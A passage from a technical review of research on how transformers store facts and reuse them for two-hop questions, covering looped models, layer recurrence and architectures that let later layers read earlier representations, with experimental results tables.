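Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order by luck, so storage order alone could not explain a complete failure on two-hop questions. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, with the other layers frozen each time. Then they trained all the layers on two-hop questions and repeated the whole cycle. The model still failed the test questions,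 and the probability it gave to the right answers stayed close to chance.

This result counts against the simplest version of the storage argument, in which a model succeeds whenever the second fact is stored in later layers than the first, but the experiment has weaknesses. The staged training made the model worse at recalling the single facts, and the final stage, which changed every layer, could have moved them. Updating only layers 12 to 24 also doesn't ensure that those layers will retrieve Hay's birthplace when the model has to infer that the question is about her, because the training questions named her.

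Balesni and colleagues suspect this last problem. They hypothesize that training on "Russ is married to Hay" shapes the model's representation of Hay for output, whereas the second lookup needs one that works as input. They also tried to make the model represent the bridge entity clearly by adding a training penalty at layer 10 that pushed the hidden state towards "Hay". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the bridge entity were reliably present.

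### One invented fact and one real one

In the same study, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on first facts that linked an invented person to something real, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model then had success answering questions about the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The pretraining data could not have contained the answer, since Nadia is invented.

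Averaged over 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions directly, with no training on two-hop questions about these people. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined them in about three in ten cases where it could recall both.

Balesni and colleagues find the contrast surprising and leave it unexplained. One possible reason is that pretraining puts a fact into many roles. Text about Scala's creator sometimes names the language and sometimes only describes it, so the model may have learned to retrieve the creator from an inferred Scala. An invented fact that always appears with its subject named would give the model no such practice. If that is right, the second fact benefits most from pretraining, and an invented second fact after a real first one should do worse. (They did not test that combination.)

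### New facts in a model that already generalises

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, give reasons for caution about weight sharing as a lasting solution, even though it should make any fact the model learns available in both positions. (They are a different team from the one that put copies of a fact into several layers of GPT-J.) They trained models with shared weights on the same kind of data as Wang and colleagues used, until the models could answer held-out questions. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts about existing entities, mixed with 8,000 old facts and two-hop questions about the old facts.

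The models could use a new fact as the first step almost at once. When the new fact was the second step, they failed, even though the logit lens showed they had found the right bridge entity. To use it there, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in combination. So even when the same weights serve both steps, learning a fact in one role doesn't immediately make it available in the other.

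He and colleagues also found that a high score on held-out questions can be misleading. In one run, they added training questions that used each held-out fact as a second step but not as a first. The model's accuracy on the original held-out questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but they did not find the bridge entity in its middle layers with the logit lens. They call this fake grokking. The logit lens might have missed a bridge entity stored in some other format, but this model also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which suggests it had learned something narrower.

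Grokking may also be less special than it appears, because the long training mainly made up for missing examples. When He and colleagues added two-hop examples that used the held-out facts in both positions, the model reached the same kind of solution in about 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without them.

### From invented facts to pretrained models

Experiments with invented facts can show what a given kind of training produces. Because the researcher knows every training example, they can rule out memorization when the model answers a held-out question correctly and missing facts when it fails. Four separate teams got closely matching results for standard transformers, finding that a fact trained only on its own does not become usable as the second step of a two-hop question. Weight sharing can remove that limit if training includes enough two-hop examples and the bridge entity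 arrives in a usable form.

Controlled training experiments can't show whether Llama 3 has a second copy of the fact about Lennon's marriage. The large pretrained models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered many two-hop questions from memory, whereas small standard models score close to zero when the second fact is held out. The pretrained models may have memorised some of the correct answers, but memorisation can't explain the result with Scala's creator. Pretrained models must therefore have acquired at least some facts in a form that works for the second step.

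The storage calculations don't carry over directly either. Random facts are as hard as possible to compress, whereas real facts follow patterns that a model can exploit (a person's spouse often comes from the same country). Some real facts also occur far more often than others. A large model might well store duplicates of famous facts and only one copy of obscure ones, and an experiment in which all facts are equally common would not detect this.

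If duplicate storage works in pretrained models as it does in small ones, two-hop accuracy should depend on both how often the training text stated the second fact and how often it used that fact about a subject it described without naming. Checking this requires a model whose training data is public. Even then, related facts often occur in the same document, which could also raise accuracy. Balesni and colleagues found that their model had some success on two-hop questions when the invented facts shared a document during fine-tuning, possibly because it learned to link the first entity directly to the answer.

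## Models that run the same layers more than once

Small models that share weights between their lower and upper layers can use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question even if that fact appeared only on its own in training. Several teams have since trained looped models, some with billions of parameters, on ordinary text. These models usually do better than standard models with the same number of weights. This might be because a second pass gives them access to stored facts again, or just because they compute for longer before answering.

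### What looping changes and what it leaves fixed

If M stands for one pass through a stack of layers, a looped model with three loops computes

scores = unembed( M( M( M( embed(text) ) ) ) )

with the same weights in every M. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, write (k ⊗ L) for k layers that run L times. A (12 ⊗ 2) model has the weights of a 12-layer model but does about as much computation per token as a 24-layer one.

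A 12-layer model that runs its layers twice can be compared with two baselines. A 12-layer model that runs them once has the same number of weights, so any difference in performance comes from the second pass. A 24-layer model that runs once does the same amount of computation with twice as many weights, so it has more room to store facts. If the looped model beats the 24-layer model on questions that combine facts, neither extra depth nor extra storage can explain the result.

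In the invented 32-layer model from earlier, a second loop would run layer 6 again after Lennon had appeared, so one copy of the fact about his marriage would be enough. Many looped models repeat only their middle layers, though, and run a few separate layers once at the start (the prelude) and a few once at the end (the coda). Facts stored in the prelude are as hard to reuse as in a standard transformer.

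### Ouro: the same capacity, better use of it

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro family, the best-known looped models trained at scale. The two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched standard models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves weights but not computation, since running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes roughly as many operations per token as running 5.6 billion once.

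Zhu and colleagues tested whether loops let a model store more by training models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people. They used the probabilities each model gave to the correct attributes to estimate how many bits it had memorised. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they had one loop or four. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reproduces this result and extends it to eight loops.

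Looping did help with tasks that use stored knowledge several times. In one such task, Mano, the model evaluates an expression such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing out any steps. The rules of this arithmetic have to be in the weights. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each version of the task.

| Layers ⊗ loops | Layer passes | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
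|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ⊗ 1 | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 2 ⊗ 1 | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 ⊗ 6 | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 ⊗ 1 | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 ⊗ 4 | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 ⊗ 1 | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 ⊗ 2 | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

On the longest expressions, three layers that run four times score 92.2%, against 34.8% for twelve separate layers with the same computation and four times as many layers' worth of weights. Extra depth can't account for that. The 12-layer model may need a copy of the arithmetic rules in every layer that does a calculation, whereas the looped model needs only one. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that looped models are easier to train because they have to find only one procedure and repeat it. (The advantage isn't universal: six layers that run twice do slightly worse than the 12-layer model on the two shorter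 versions.)

Zhu and colleagues' other task used three-hop questions about invented people, with the facts stored in the model's weights. They varied the share of all possible questions that appeared in training from 2.5% to 25%. Six-layer models that ran their layers two or four times generally needed fewer examples than a six-layer model that ran them once, and learned faster from the same examples. They also trained a 24-layer model that used as much computation as the four-loop model, and report that looped models often need far fewer examples than an unlooped model with the same computation.

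In both tasks, looped models learn to combine knowledge more easily, but this doesn't show that looping lets a model combine a fact with others when it has seen that fact only on its own. Every Mano expression uses the same few rules, in every position. In the three-hop task, 15% of the possible questions is 120,000 examples, so nearly every fact probably appeared in several positions during training.

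Zhu and colleagues conjecture that looping lets a model retrieve facts it missed on the first pass. They support this with a proof about a simplified looped transformer that must decide whether a chain of facts connects two entities. If the longest chain has D links, the model needs only about log₂ D loops, because each loop doubles the length of the known chains by joining them end to end. The proof assumes attention in both directions and a hidden state twice as wide as the number of entities. They say the proof alone doesn't explain Ouro's results.

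### Extra loops for a single fact

Ouro's scores also rise with each loop on ordinary benchmarks. On MMLU, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. With eight loops, twice as many as in training, the score drops to 64.5%. Ouro learned in training to spread its work over four loops, so stopping early may leave a single lookup unfinished. The gains over the first four loops therefore don't establish that the model retrieves one fact per loop.

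There is direct evidence that looking up one fact can take several loops. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* uses a tuned lens to follow single facts through models with an 11-layer stack and eight loops. When the models had memorised facts about 20,000 people, the attributes took about 3.9 loops to reach 95% of their final readability. With 100,000 people, they took about 6.7 loops, although their final readability was almost the same.

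Much of this delay came from the training method, which scored only the final loop's answer. When training scored the answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop. In standard models of the same total depth, with 44 or 88 separate layers, facts reached half their final readability 81–88% of the way through the layers. In the looped models, they reached that point after 23–65% of the depth.

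### Comparisons at equal computation on ordinary text

Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and standard models on 250 billion tokens, with a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters as the main baseline. They tested the models on recalling facts without supporting text ("closed-book"), answering questions about a supplied passage ("open-book"), and doing simple tasks that need reasoning but no outside knowledge. The table shows average accuracy.

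| Model | Layer passes | Closed-book | Open-book | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 24 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, once | 12 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, twice | 24 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 51.2% |
| 12 layers, middle 4 repeated four times | 24 | 11.0% | 32.3% | 56.5% |
| 4 layers, once | 4 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, six times | 24 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 56.9% |

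All the looped models beat the 24-layer model on simple reasoning, even the one with a sixth as many layers. On closed-book questions, repeating the whole stack closes only 37–58% of the gap between the small model and the 24-layer one. These results fit the view that looping helps a model use knowledge but not store it.

However, loops raise closed-book scores, which is surprising if they add no storage. One likely reason is that a low-scoring model fails to use many of the facts it stores, and extra passes help it find some of them. The model that repeats only its middle layers almost matches the 24-layer model on closed-book questions with half as many layers. It runs its first four layers only once, so its gain can't come from returning to the earliest layers.

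Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off more precisely. They trained 116 models at several sizes and budgets, all with a total depth of 20 layer passes, and varied how many of those passes were repeats. They then fitted the formula

loss = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

The loss is the model's error in predicting text, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the number of loops. N_once is the number of weights that run once, and N_rec is the number in the loop. The other constants come from the fit. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a layer helps compared with adding a new one. It would be 1 if repeating helped as much, and 0 if repeating didn't help at all.

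The measured exponent φ was 0.46, so running a block four times is worth about 4^0.46, or 1.9, separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like a standard model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as a standard model with one billion. At equal computation, every added loop made text prediction worse.

The exponent for questions about stored knowledge was also below 1, though higher than 0.46. Differences in reasoning were too small to measure at this scale, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the reasoning gains that Saunshi and colleagues found. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by carrying two parallel residual streams from loop to loop instead of one. How much a repeat helps therefore depends partly on how the model passes information between loops.

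### A bridge entity that the next loop cannot use

A looped model can still fail even when it has both the right fact and the right bridge entity. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on two separate sets of 500 invented entities. Each set had 5,000 facts. Training included every fact on its own and 10,000 two-hop questions about the first set, but no two-hop questions about the second. The model ran its stack of layers twice, once for each hop.

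The model learned every individual fact and answered all its training questions correctly. It scored 71.1% on new two-hop questions about the first set, but only 8.3% on those about the second. Yet applying the unembedding matrix after the first loop gave the correct bridge entity a probability of 1.000 in both sets. The model also retrieved every individual fact correctly after one loop, so the shared weights held the second fact needed for each question.

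The problem was how the bridge entity was represented. In the second loop, the layers receive a hidden state instead of a token embedding, and the average cosine similarity between that state and the bridge entity's embedding was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. A state can be closer to "John Lennon" than to any other token, and so produce the right name, while mostly encoding other information.

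Fu and colleagues tested this without any further training. Between the two loops, at the one position that held the bridge entity, they replaced the state h with

(1 − α) · h + α · e

where e is the rescaled embedding of whichever token the state already predicted. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy on both sets approached 100%.

In this experiment, the number of loops, the weights and the stored facts all stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from extra depth. The correction supplied no new information, since it used the model's own prediction. Once the second loop received the bridge entity in a usable form, it could retrieve facts that were never part of a two-hop question in training.

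Fu and colleagues used this finding to build DiscoLoop, which makes the correction part of the architecture. After every loop, the model converts the hidden state at each position into a prediction over the vocabulary, averages the token embeddings weighted by that prediction, and adds the result to the state. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on their two-hop tasks, with fewer training steps than the plain looped model. It also did better than other looped models in a test with ordinary text.

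### Training on every token

Fu and colleagues trained their models to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen used the same two sets of entities but wrote the facts as short sentences, which let them compare both kinds of training. They tested DiscoLoop and a standard model with eight separate layers, which did as much computation as their plain looped model did by running four layers twice. Like the plain looped model, neither answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second set correctly under either kind of training.

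DiscoLoop's failure is surprising after its earlier success, and Zhang and Chen trace it to the position where the model gives its answer. DiscoLoop adds its first-loop guess back into the state there, so the second loop can copy it. For a single fact the guess is already right, so copying works, and training stops strengthening the lookup that two-hop questions need. When they removed the feedback at only that position, using the original symbolic format, DiscoLoop answered 97% and 100% of the questions correctly in two runs.

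The paper's Baton models pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding. After training on answers only, two of the three designs ended with 96–100% accuracy on the second set. One of these two adds almost no computation to the plain looped model. The eight-layer model failed despite having the same depth and about twice the parameters, so the Baton results are good evidence that the second loop reused the facts.

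Training on every token undid much of this. The simplest Baton design's accuracy fell to about zero because, in a phrase like "Imagine's performer's spouse", the model has to predict "spouse" at the same position where Baton needs it to predict "John Lennon". Zhang and Chen confirmed this by removing that one target from training. Peak accuracy rose from zero to 81–98%, although it fell again later in training.

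A design that finds the bridge entity in a separate stream, which has no prediction target of its own, performed better. In six runs, its accuracy peaked at 50–98% but finished at 14–86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but failed at the second hop. Changing some of the other targets raised the average peak from 78% to 93% but didn't stop the decline. Zhang and Chen used tiny models and a language with a rigid format, so the effect might be weaker in ordinary text. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that a looped language model will reuse its facts just because its architecture allows it.

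### Following longer chains of stored facts

Looped models can do much better when training covers more combinations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped models trained from scratch first memorise their training questions, then learn new combinations of familiar facts, and finally combine facts that were never combined in training. With extra loops, they can answer questions that require more hops than any in training, but too many loops make the answers worse.

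*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* examines a model that runs a block of four layers six times. The prompt names only the first entity and the relations, so the model must recall the facts from its weights. Probes decoded the intermediate entities in the right order over successive loops.

A further experiment tested whether the model was using the intermediate entities. In ten-hop questions, the researchers found the furthest intermediate entity the model had reached and replaced the part of the hidden state that identified it with the matching part from another question with the same remaining relations. If the model retrieves each fact from the current entity, it should then follow the new chain. It did so in 79–97% of cases when the change was made in loops 2 to 5, 68 to 82 percentage points more often than after an equally large change in random directions.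 When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

These results show that the model looked up facts about an entity that was not in its prompt, and that it did so at several points in the chain with the same four layers. But the researchers did not train a standard 24-layer model on the same chains, so the experiment does not show how much sharing weights contributed.

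There is also a hint that looping hadn't entirely replaced duplicate storage. After a change of entity, a single further loop usually brought the next two entities in the new chain into the hidden states, and sometimes a third. To retrieve two facts in sequence within one pass, a block of four layers probably has to store some facts at more than one depth. (The inserted state might also have carried traces of the next entity, which would make the second lookup easier.)

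### How later loops repair two-hop answers in Ouro

Mu and Wang tested the released Ouro models on two-hop questions, but with the facts in the prompt. Each prompt described four people, four boxes and four colours, in lines such as "Bob has box D." The question asked for the colour in a certain person's box. After one loop, both models could answer nearly every question about a single line, but the smaller model answered only 58% of the two-hop questions correctly and the larger model 65%. By the third loop, these figures had risen to 93.8% and 99.5%.

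At the last position, where the model gives its answer, Mu and Wang replaced the first loop's attention queries with those from the same layers and heads in the third loop. This corrected 90% and 97% of the answers that had been wrong after the first loop and right after the third. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours. Unlike back-patching, this method used the same layers for every question.

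They also ran the reverse test, holding the query at its first-loop value through loops 2 to 4, and the entire improvement from looping disappeared. To check whether the damage was general, they added questions that named the box as well as the person, so the model did not have to work out the bridge entity. Freezing the query lowered the smaller model's scores by 38 percentage points on the original questions and 21 on these easier ones. The larger model's scores fell by 35 and 5 points. The damage is therefore partly specific to combining facts, more clearly in the larger model.

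The later queries seem to carry the bridge entity. When Mu and Wang inserted a query from a prompt in which the same person owned a different box, the models most often gave the colour of that other box in the current prompt (45% and 48% of cases). The larger model also gave the colour on the matching line in 35% of cases, which suggests that its queries partly encode position. The value vectors also matter, since freezing them on the two relevant lines removed the improvement too.

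The main limitation for studying the reuse of stored facts is that the models did not have to recall anything from their weights. The facts were in the prompt, where attention in any layer could reach them, so the second hop did not require returning to an early layer. The effect was also weaker on natural questions with supporting passages, where the inserted queries corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% for queries from other questions, and made no clear difference in the smaller model.

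The experiments also do not show that looping is responsible. Similar exchanges in two ordinary transformers had little effect, but they moved queries down by at most 16 layers, while two loops of the smaller Ouro model span 48 layers. A fairer comparison would move queries equally far in a standard model trained to give answers at several depths.

### Which layers benefit from repetition

If early layers hold the facts a model has to use again, repeating those layers should help most. Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *Intra-Layer Recurrence in Transformers for Language Modeling*, tested different repetition patterns in a tiny model with four layers and 1.2 million parameters. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows the results for models without explicit information about word order and for models with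 rotary encoding, a common way to supply it.

| Runs of layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total runs | Perplexity, no position information | Perplexity, rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 16.57 | 15.56 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 15.17 | 14.40 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 15.84 | 13.93 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 16.54 | 14.30 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 16.98 | 15.02 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 14.64 | 13.77 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | 14.62 | 14.57 |
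| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 15.07 | 14.15 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 8 | 15.59 | 13.96 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 17.54 | 14.24 |

Without position information, the best pattern lowers perplexity from 16.57 to 14.62 but takes about twice the training computation. Patterns with the same number of layer runs take about the same computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of repeating early layers in these models. With rotary encoding, the ranking of the patterns is much less clear. This may be because a model without position information has to work out word order in its first layers, and repeating them helps. In a model with 100 million parameters, repeating the second layer once lowered perplexity only from 18.09 to 17.97.

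In this kind of repetition, each layer repeats immediately, before the next one runs, so an earlier layer can't use a later layer's result, whatever the effect on perplexity. If layer 1 stores a fact about an entity that layer 3 identifies, layer 1 has finished all its runs before layer 3 identifies the entity. Nguyen and Lin's results concern where extra processing helps, so they aren't evidence that models return to earlier layers to retrieve facts.

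*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-layer model in which each layer learns how many times to run. After each run, a small component added to the layer estimates whether to stop. The layer's output is an average over the runs, weighted by the probability of stopping at each. Although training did not penalise extra runs, the early layers learned to repeat very little and the later layers much more. This is the opposite of what Nguyen and Lin's best patterns would suggest, though the models differ in size and in how the repeats are chosen.

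Frey and colleagues also gave some models memory banks, which are extra sets of learned keys and values. The table below shows accuracy on questions about everyday knowledge and prediction error on mathematics (lower is better).

| Model | Everyday knowledge | Error on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no repeats | 0.477 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 runs each | 0.501 | 1.687 |
| 36 layers, no repeats | 0.523 | 1.801 |
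| 12 wider layers, no repeats | 0.459 | 2.108 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 runs each, memory (three versions) | 0.472, 0.481, 0.511 | 1.619, 1.662, 1.616 |
| 36 wider layers, no repeats | 0.535 | 1.761 |

Frey and colleagues conclude that loops help with mathematics and that memory banks recover some everyday knowledge. The mathematics result is fairly strong, because the looped model beats a 36-layer model that uses the same amount of computation. The evidence for memory is weaker, because only one of the three versions with memory answers more everyday questions correctly than the looped model without it, and both 36-layer models score higher than that version. Differences of 0.02 may also be noise, because the model with wider layers scored lower than the basic one despite having more weights.

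Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, added loops to finished models without changing any weights. Simply running a block of layers again usually made the answers worse, because the later layers had never received such states. So they moved the state only part of the way on each run. If g(x) is the block's output for the state x and the block runs K times, each step is

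new x = (1 − 1/K) · x + (1/K) · g(x)

The full method also mixes in the output of a single ordinary run. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 2.64 percentage points. Repeating about four layers in the middle of the stack worked best. In a smaller Qwen3 model, repeating four layers with a simpler version of the method raised the average score over 16 tests by 0.55 points. Repeating six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

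Chen and colleagues found their largest gains on knowledge-heavy tests, but these gains do not necessarily reflect better access to facts. Their method is designed to reach the same final state more accurately, as a calculation with smaller steps would, not to add a reasoning step. It also repeats only a few neighbouring layers. If the bridge entity appears in layer 15, the loop could run layer 12 again with that entity available, but not layer 3.

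A different approach keeps the number of layers fixed and shares only some of their weights. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) did this in mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs in each layer. When groups of four neighbouring layers shared one set of MLPs but each layer kept its own attention, models with up to 7 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy. Accuracy fell much more when the layers shared attention as well. So middle layers may not need separate stores of knowledge as long as each can collect different information for the lookup. Models did better when the first and last two layers kept their own weights, although part of that benefit may come from the extra parameters. None of these tests involved two-hop questions about stored facts.

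Researchers can also return later results to earlier layers without running the whole model again. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReFlux, which sends back only what the intervening layers have added to the state. A small trained router picks the layers. When a second run used this feedback, accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on multi-hop tasks and by a little over 2 points on average across all tests. Another version avoids the second run by feeding the result to the next tokens, and it kept most of the gains, so feedback can help without much extra computation. The multi-hop tasks required the models to combine separate pieces of evidence, so they don't separately test the use of facts stored in early weights.

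### Reuse of stored facts or extra depth

To show that looping reuses stored facts, an experiment needs facts stored in the model's weights, a second fact that was never used as a second step in training, and a control that uses the same amount of computation. Few studies meet all three requirements.

| Study | Control with the same computation | Where the facts are | Second fact trained only on its own |
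|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chen | 8 separate layers | Weights | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, Mano | 12 separate layers | Weights (rules of arithmetic) | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, three-hop | 24 separate layers | Weights | Probably not |
| Saunshi and colleagues | 24 separate layers | Weights or prompt, depending on the test | Unknown |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 20 separate layers | Weights or prompt, depending on the test | Unknown |
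| Frey and colleagues | 36 separate layers | Mostly weights | Unknown |
| Nguyen and Lin | Other repetition patterns only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mu and Wang | Two ordinary models, over shorter distances | Prompt | Does not apply |

The weight-sharing experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also meet all three conditions. Together with the correction that Fu and colleagues made between loops, they are strong evidence that looped models can reuse a single store of facts, though all of this work used small models and invented facts.

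The evidence that looped models reuse stored facts is much weaker for models trained on ordinary text. These models do best on reasoning and mathematics, where extra steps help regardless of what the layers store. The Ouro paper compares its model with standard models of other sizes and training histories, not with a 96-layer model trained on the same text. Training such a model would be expensive, but fact editing offers a cheaper test. In standard models, editing a fact in an early layer rarely changes the answer to a question that needs that fact as its second step. Ouro runs its early layers four times, so if it reuses facts stored in those layers, the same kind of edit should change many more of those answers.

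## Giving later layers direct access to early representations

A looped model runs its early layers again on a later result. Other designs run each layer once but let later layers read the early layers' outputs directly. This is reuse only in a weaker sense, because it reuses the early layers' outputs rather than the layers themselves.

In the hypothetical model that stores Lennon's marriage only in layer 6, a direct path from early representations to later layers wouldn't answer the Imagine question, because layer 6 runs before the model identifies Lennon as the performer. The path could help if the text had already named Lennon, as in "John Lennon grew up in Liverpool. The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Layer 6 might then have added information about Ono to the state at "Lennon", and layer 18 could retrieve it from there even if the layers in between had obscured it.

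### How early information gets buried

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two ways a standard transformer can lose early information. The first is mixing. If layer 3 adds 2 along some direction of the residual stream and layer 7 adds 5, layer 30 receives 7 and can't distinguish this from 4 plus 3. The second is dilution, in which each contribution becomes a smaller part of the sum as the sum grows. In Kimi Team's baseline model, the layers' outputs grew steadily larger with depth, which suggests that later layers had to add larger vectors to have the same influence.

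Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, looked for this loss directly. They trained classifiers on the value vectors that attention uses to distinguish "is", "are", "was" and "were". In later layers, the classifiers were almost perfect for a model with direct access to earlier layers, but much worse for a standard model. Direct access gave no such advantage in the hidden states, where it sometimes made the four words harder to separate. The experiment tested differences between words, so it doesn't show that facts get lost.

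### Mixing keys and values from earlier layers

Gerasimov and colleagues' design, Layer-Integrated Memory (LIMe), lets each attention head combine keys and values from its own layer and all earlier ones. For head *h* in layer *l*, the new keys and values are

K̃_(l,h) = Σ R_(l′,h′,h) · K_(l′,h′)

Ṽ_(l,h) = Σ R_(l′,h′,h) · V_(l′,h′)

where the sums run over every head h′ in every layer l′ up to *l*. The query still comes from the current layer. Each layer learns its own set of weights R, which stay the same for every text once training ends. Models already store the keys and values of every layer while generating text, so LIMe needs almost no extra memory.

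With about a billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, LIMe had 1.15% lower perplexity than a matching Llama-type model, or 0.91% lower when both used a common memory-saving form of attention. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 54.2%, compared with 50.3% for the Llama-type model and 52.2% for Hyper-Connections, a design with several parallel residual streams. The gain over the Llama-type model is weaker than it looks, because more than four fifths of it comes from two tests on which that model did worse than guessing. Guessing scores 50% on those two tests and on three of the others, and no model scored above 57% on any of the five. On the remaining two tests, both about science, all the models did far better than chance, and LIMe gained less than one point.

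The difference was smaller between models with 360 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, where LIMe averaged 45.1% and the standard model 44.2%. LIMe helped more with tasks that involve many intermediate results. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, small models trained for the task scored 71.6% with LIMe and 41.3% without it. On logic puzzles that use invented categories and state all their facts in the prompt, the scores were 77.8% and 69.4%.

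To find out which earlier layers matter, Gerasimov and colleagues restricted what each head could draw on in a model with 150 million parameters.

| Earlier keys and values available | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 16.46 |
| Plain average of all layers | 16.46 |
| Two most recent layers | 16.28 |
| Six most recent layers | 16.14 |
| First two layers and the preceding one | 15.97 |
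| First four layers and the preceding one | 15.96 |
| All layers, learned weights | 15.93 |

Access to the first two layers and the preceding one gives about 91% of the full benefit. This fits the learned weights in the billion-parameter model, whose last layers drew noticeably on the first two sets of keys and values. In 128-layer models, limiting heads to the first 15 layers and their own gave a perplexity of 20.50, slightly better than the 20.72 with access to everything. The standard model had a perplexity of 23.73.

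These results might seem to support the idea that later layers need early knowledge. But the first layer computes its keys and values from the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP sublayer has run. The second layer computes its own after only one layer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about which word is at each position and what is near it. A fact that the MLP in layer 6 retrieves would be in neither set. (The embeddings themselves may hold some facts, as they did in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model.)

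Access to earlier layers wasn't enough by itself either. When each head could use only the same-numbered head in earlier layers, perplexity rose to 16.99, worse than the standard model's.

### Gating the first layer's values

A cheaper design, ResFormer, gives every later layer access to the first layer's values alone. In layer *n*, it replaces the usual values V_n with

V′_n = λ₁ · V₁ + λ₂ · V_n

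The learned weight λ₁ is the same for every token and head in a layer. Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *SATFormer*, argue that some tokens and heads need early information more than others. Their model computes a separate gate, α, for each token and each head that has its own values:

α = ReLU(x · W)

V′_n = V_n + α · V₁

Here x is the rescaled hidden state at that token, W is a learned matrix, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a gate can close completely.

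Gunasekaran and colleagues trained models at four sizes, from 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters. SATFormer predicted text better than ResFormer and a standard transformer at every size. The largest models were trained on 30 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, SATFormer averaged 51.96%, ResFormer 51.29% and the standard transformer 51.23%. SATFormer's lead over ResFormer was 0.67 points at this size, but only 0.02 points at 760 million parameters. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be noise. More than half of the net gain at 1.3 billion parameters comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. That word has often appeared earlier in the passage.

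SATFormer also averaged 29.9% on six retrieval benchmarks, against 28.4% for ResFormer and 28.1% for the standard model. These benchmarks test whether a model can find information in the prompt, not whether it can recall it from its weights. The biggest improvement over ResFormer was from 27.9% to 32.4% on SWDE, which involves extracting details from web pages. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, SATFormer scored 0.4 points higher than ResFormer.

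The learned gates were mostly closed in the early and middle layers, and a few heads in later layers accounted for most of the access to V₁. Closing the gates or fixing them at their average value made text prediction worse. In the later layers, features that Gunasekaran and colleagues label "semantic" passed through more strongly than features for punctuation or code, but the label is broad and covers word fragments such as "ology" and "Mc" and even suffixes such as "ing".

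V₁ comes directly from the embeddings, so this path can supply a word's identity but nothing that an MLP has retrieved about it. The word's identity is enough to explain the retrieval results, because copying a name from a document depends on identifying it exactly.

### Weighting every earlier output

Kimi Team's design gives access to much more, including what the early MLPs have added. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted one:

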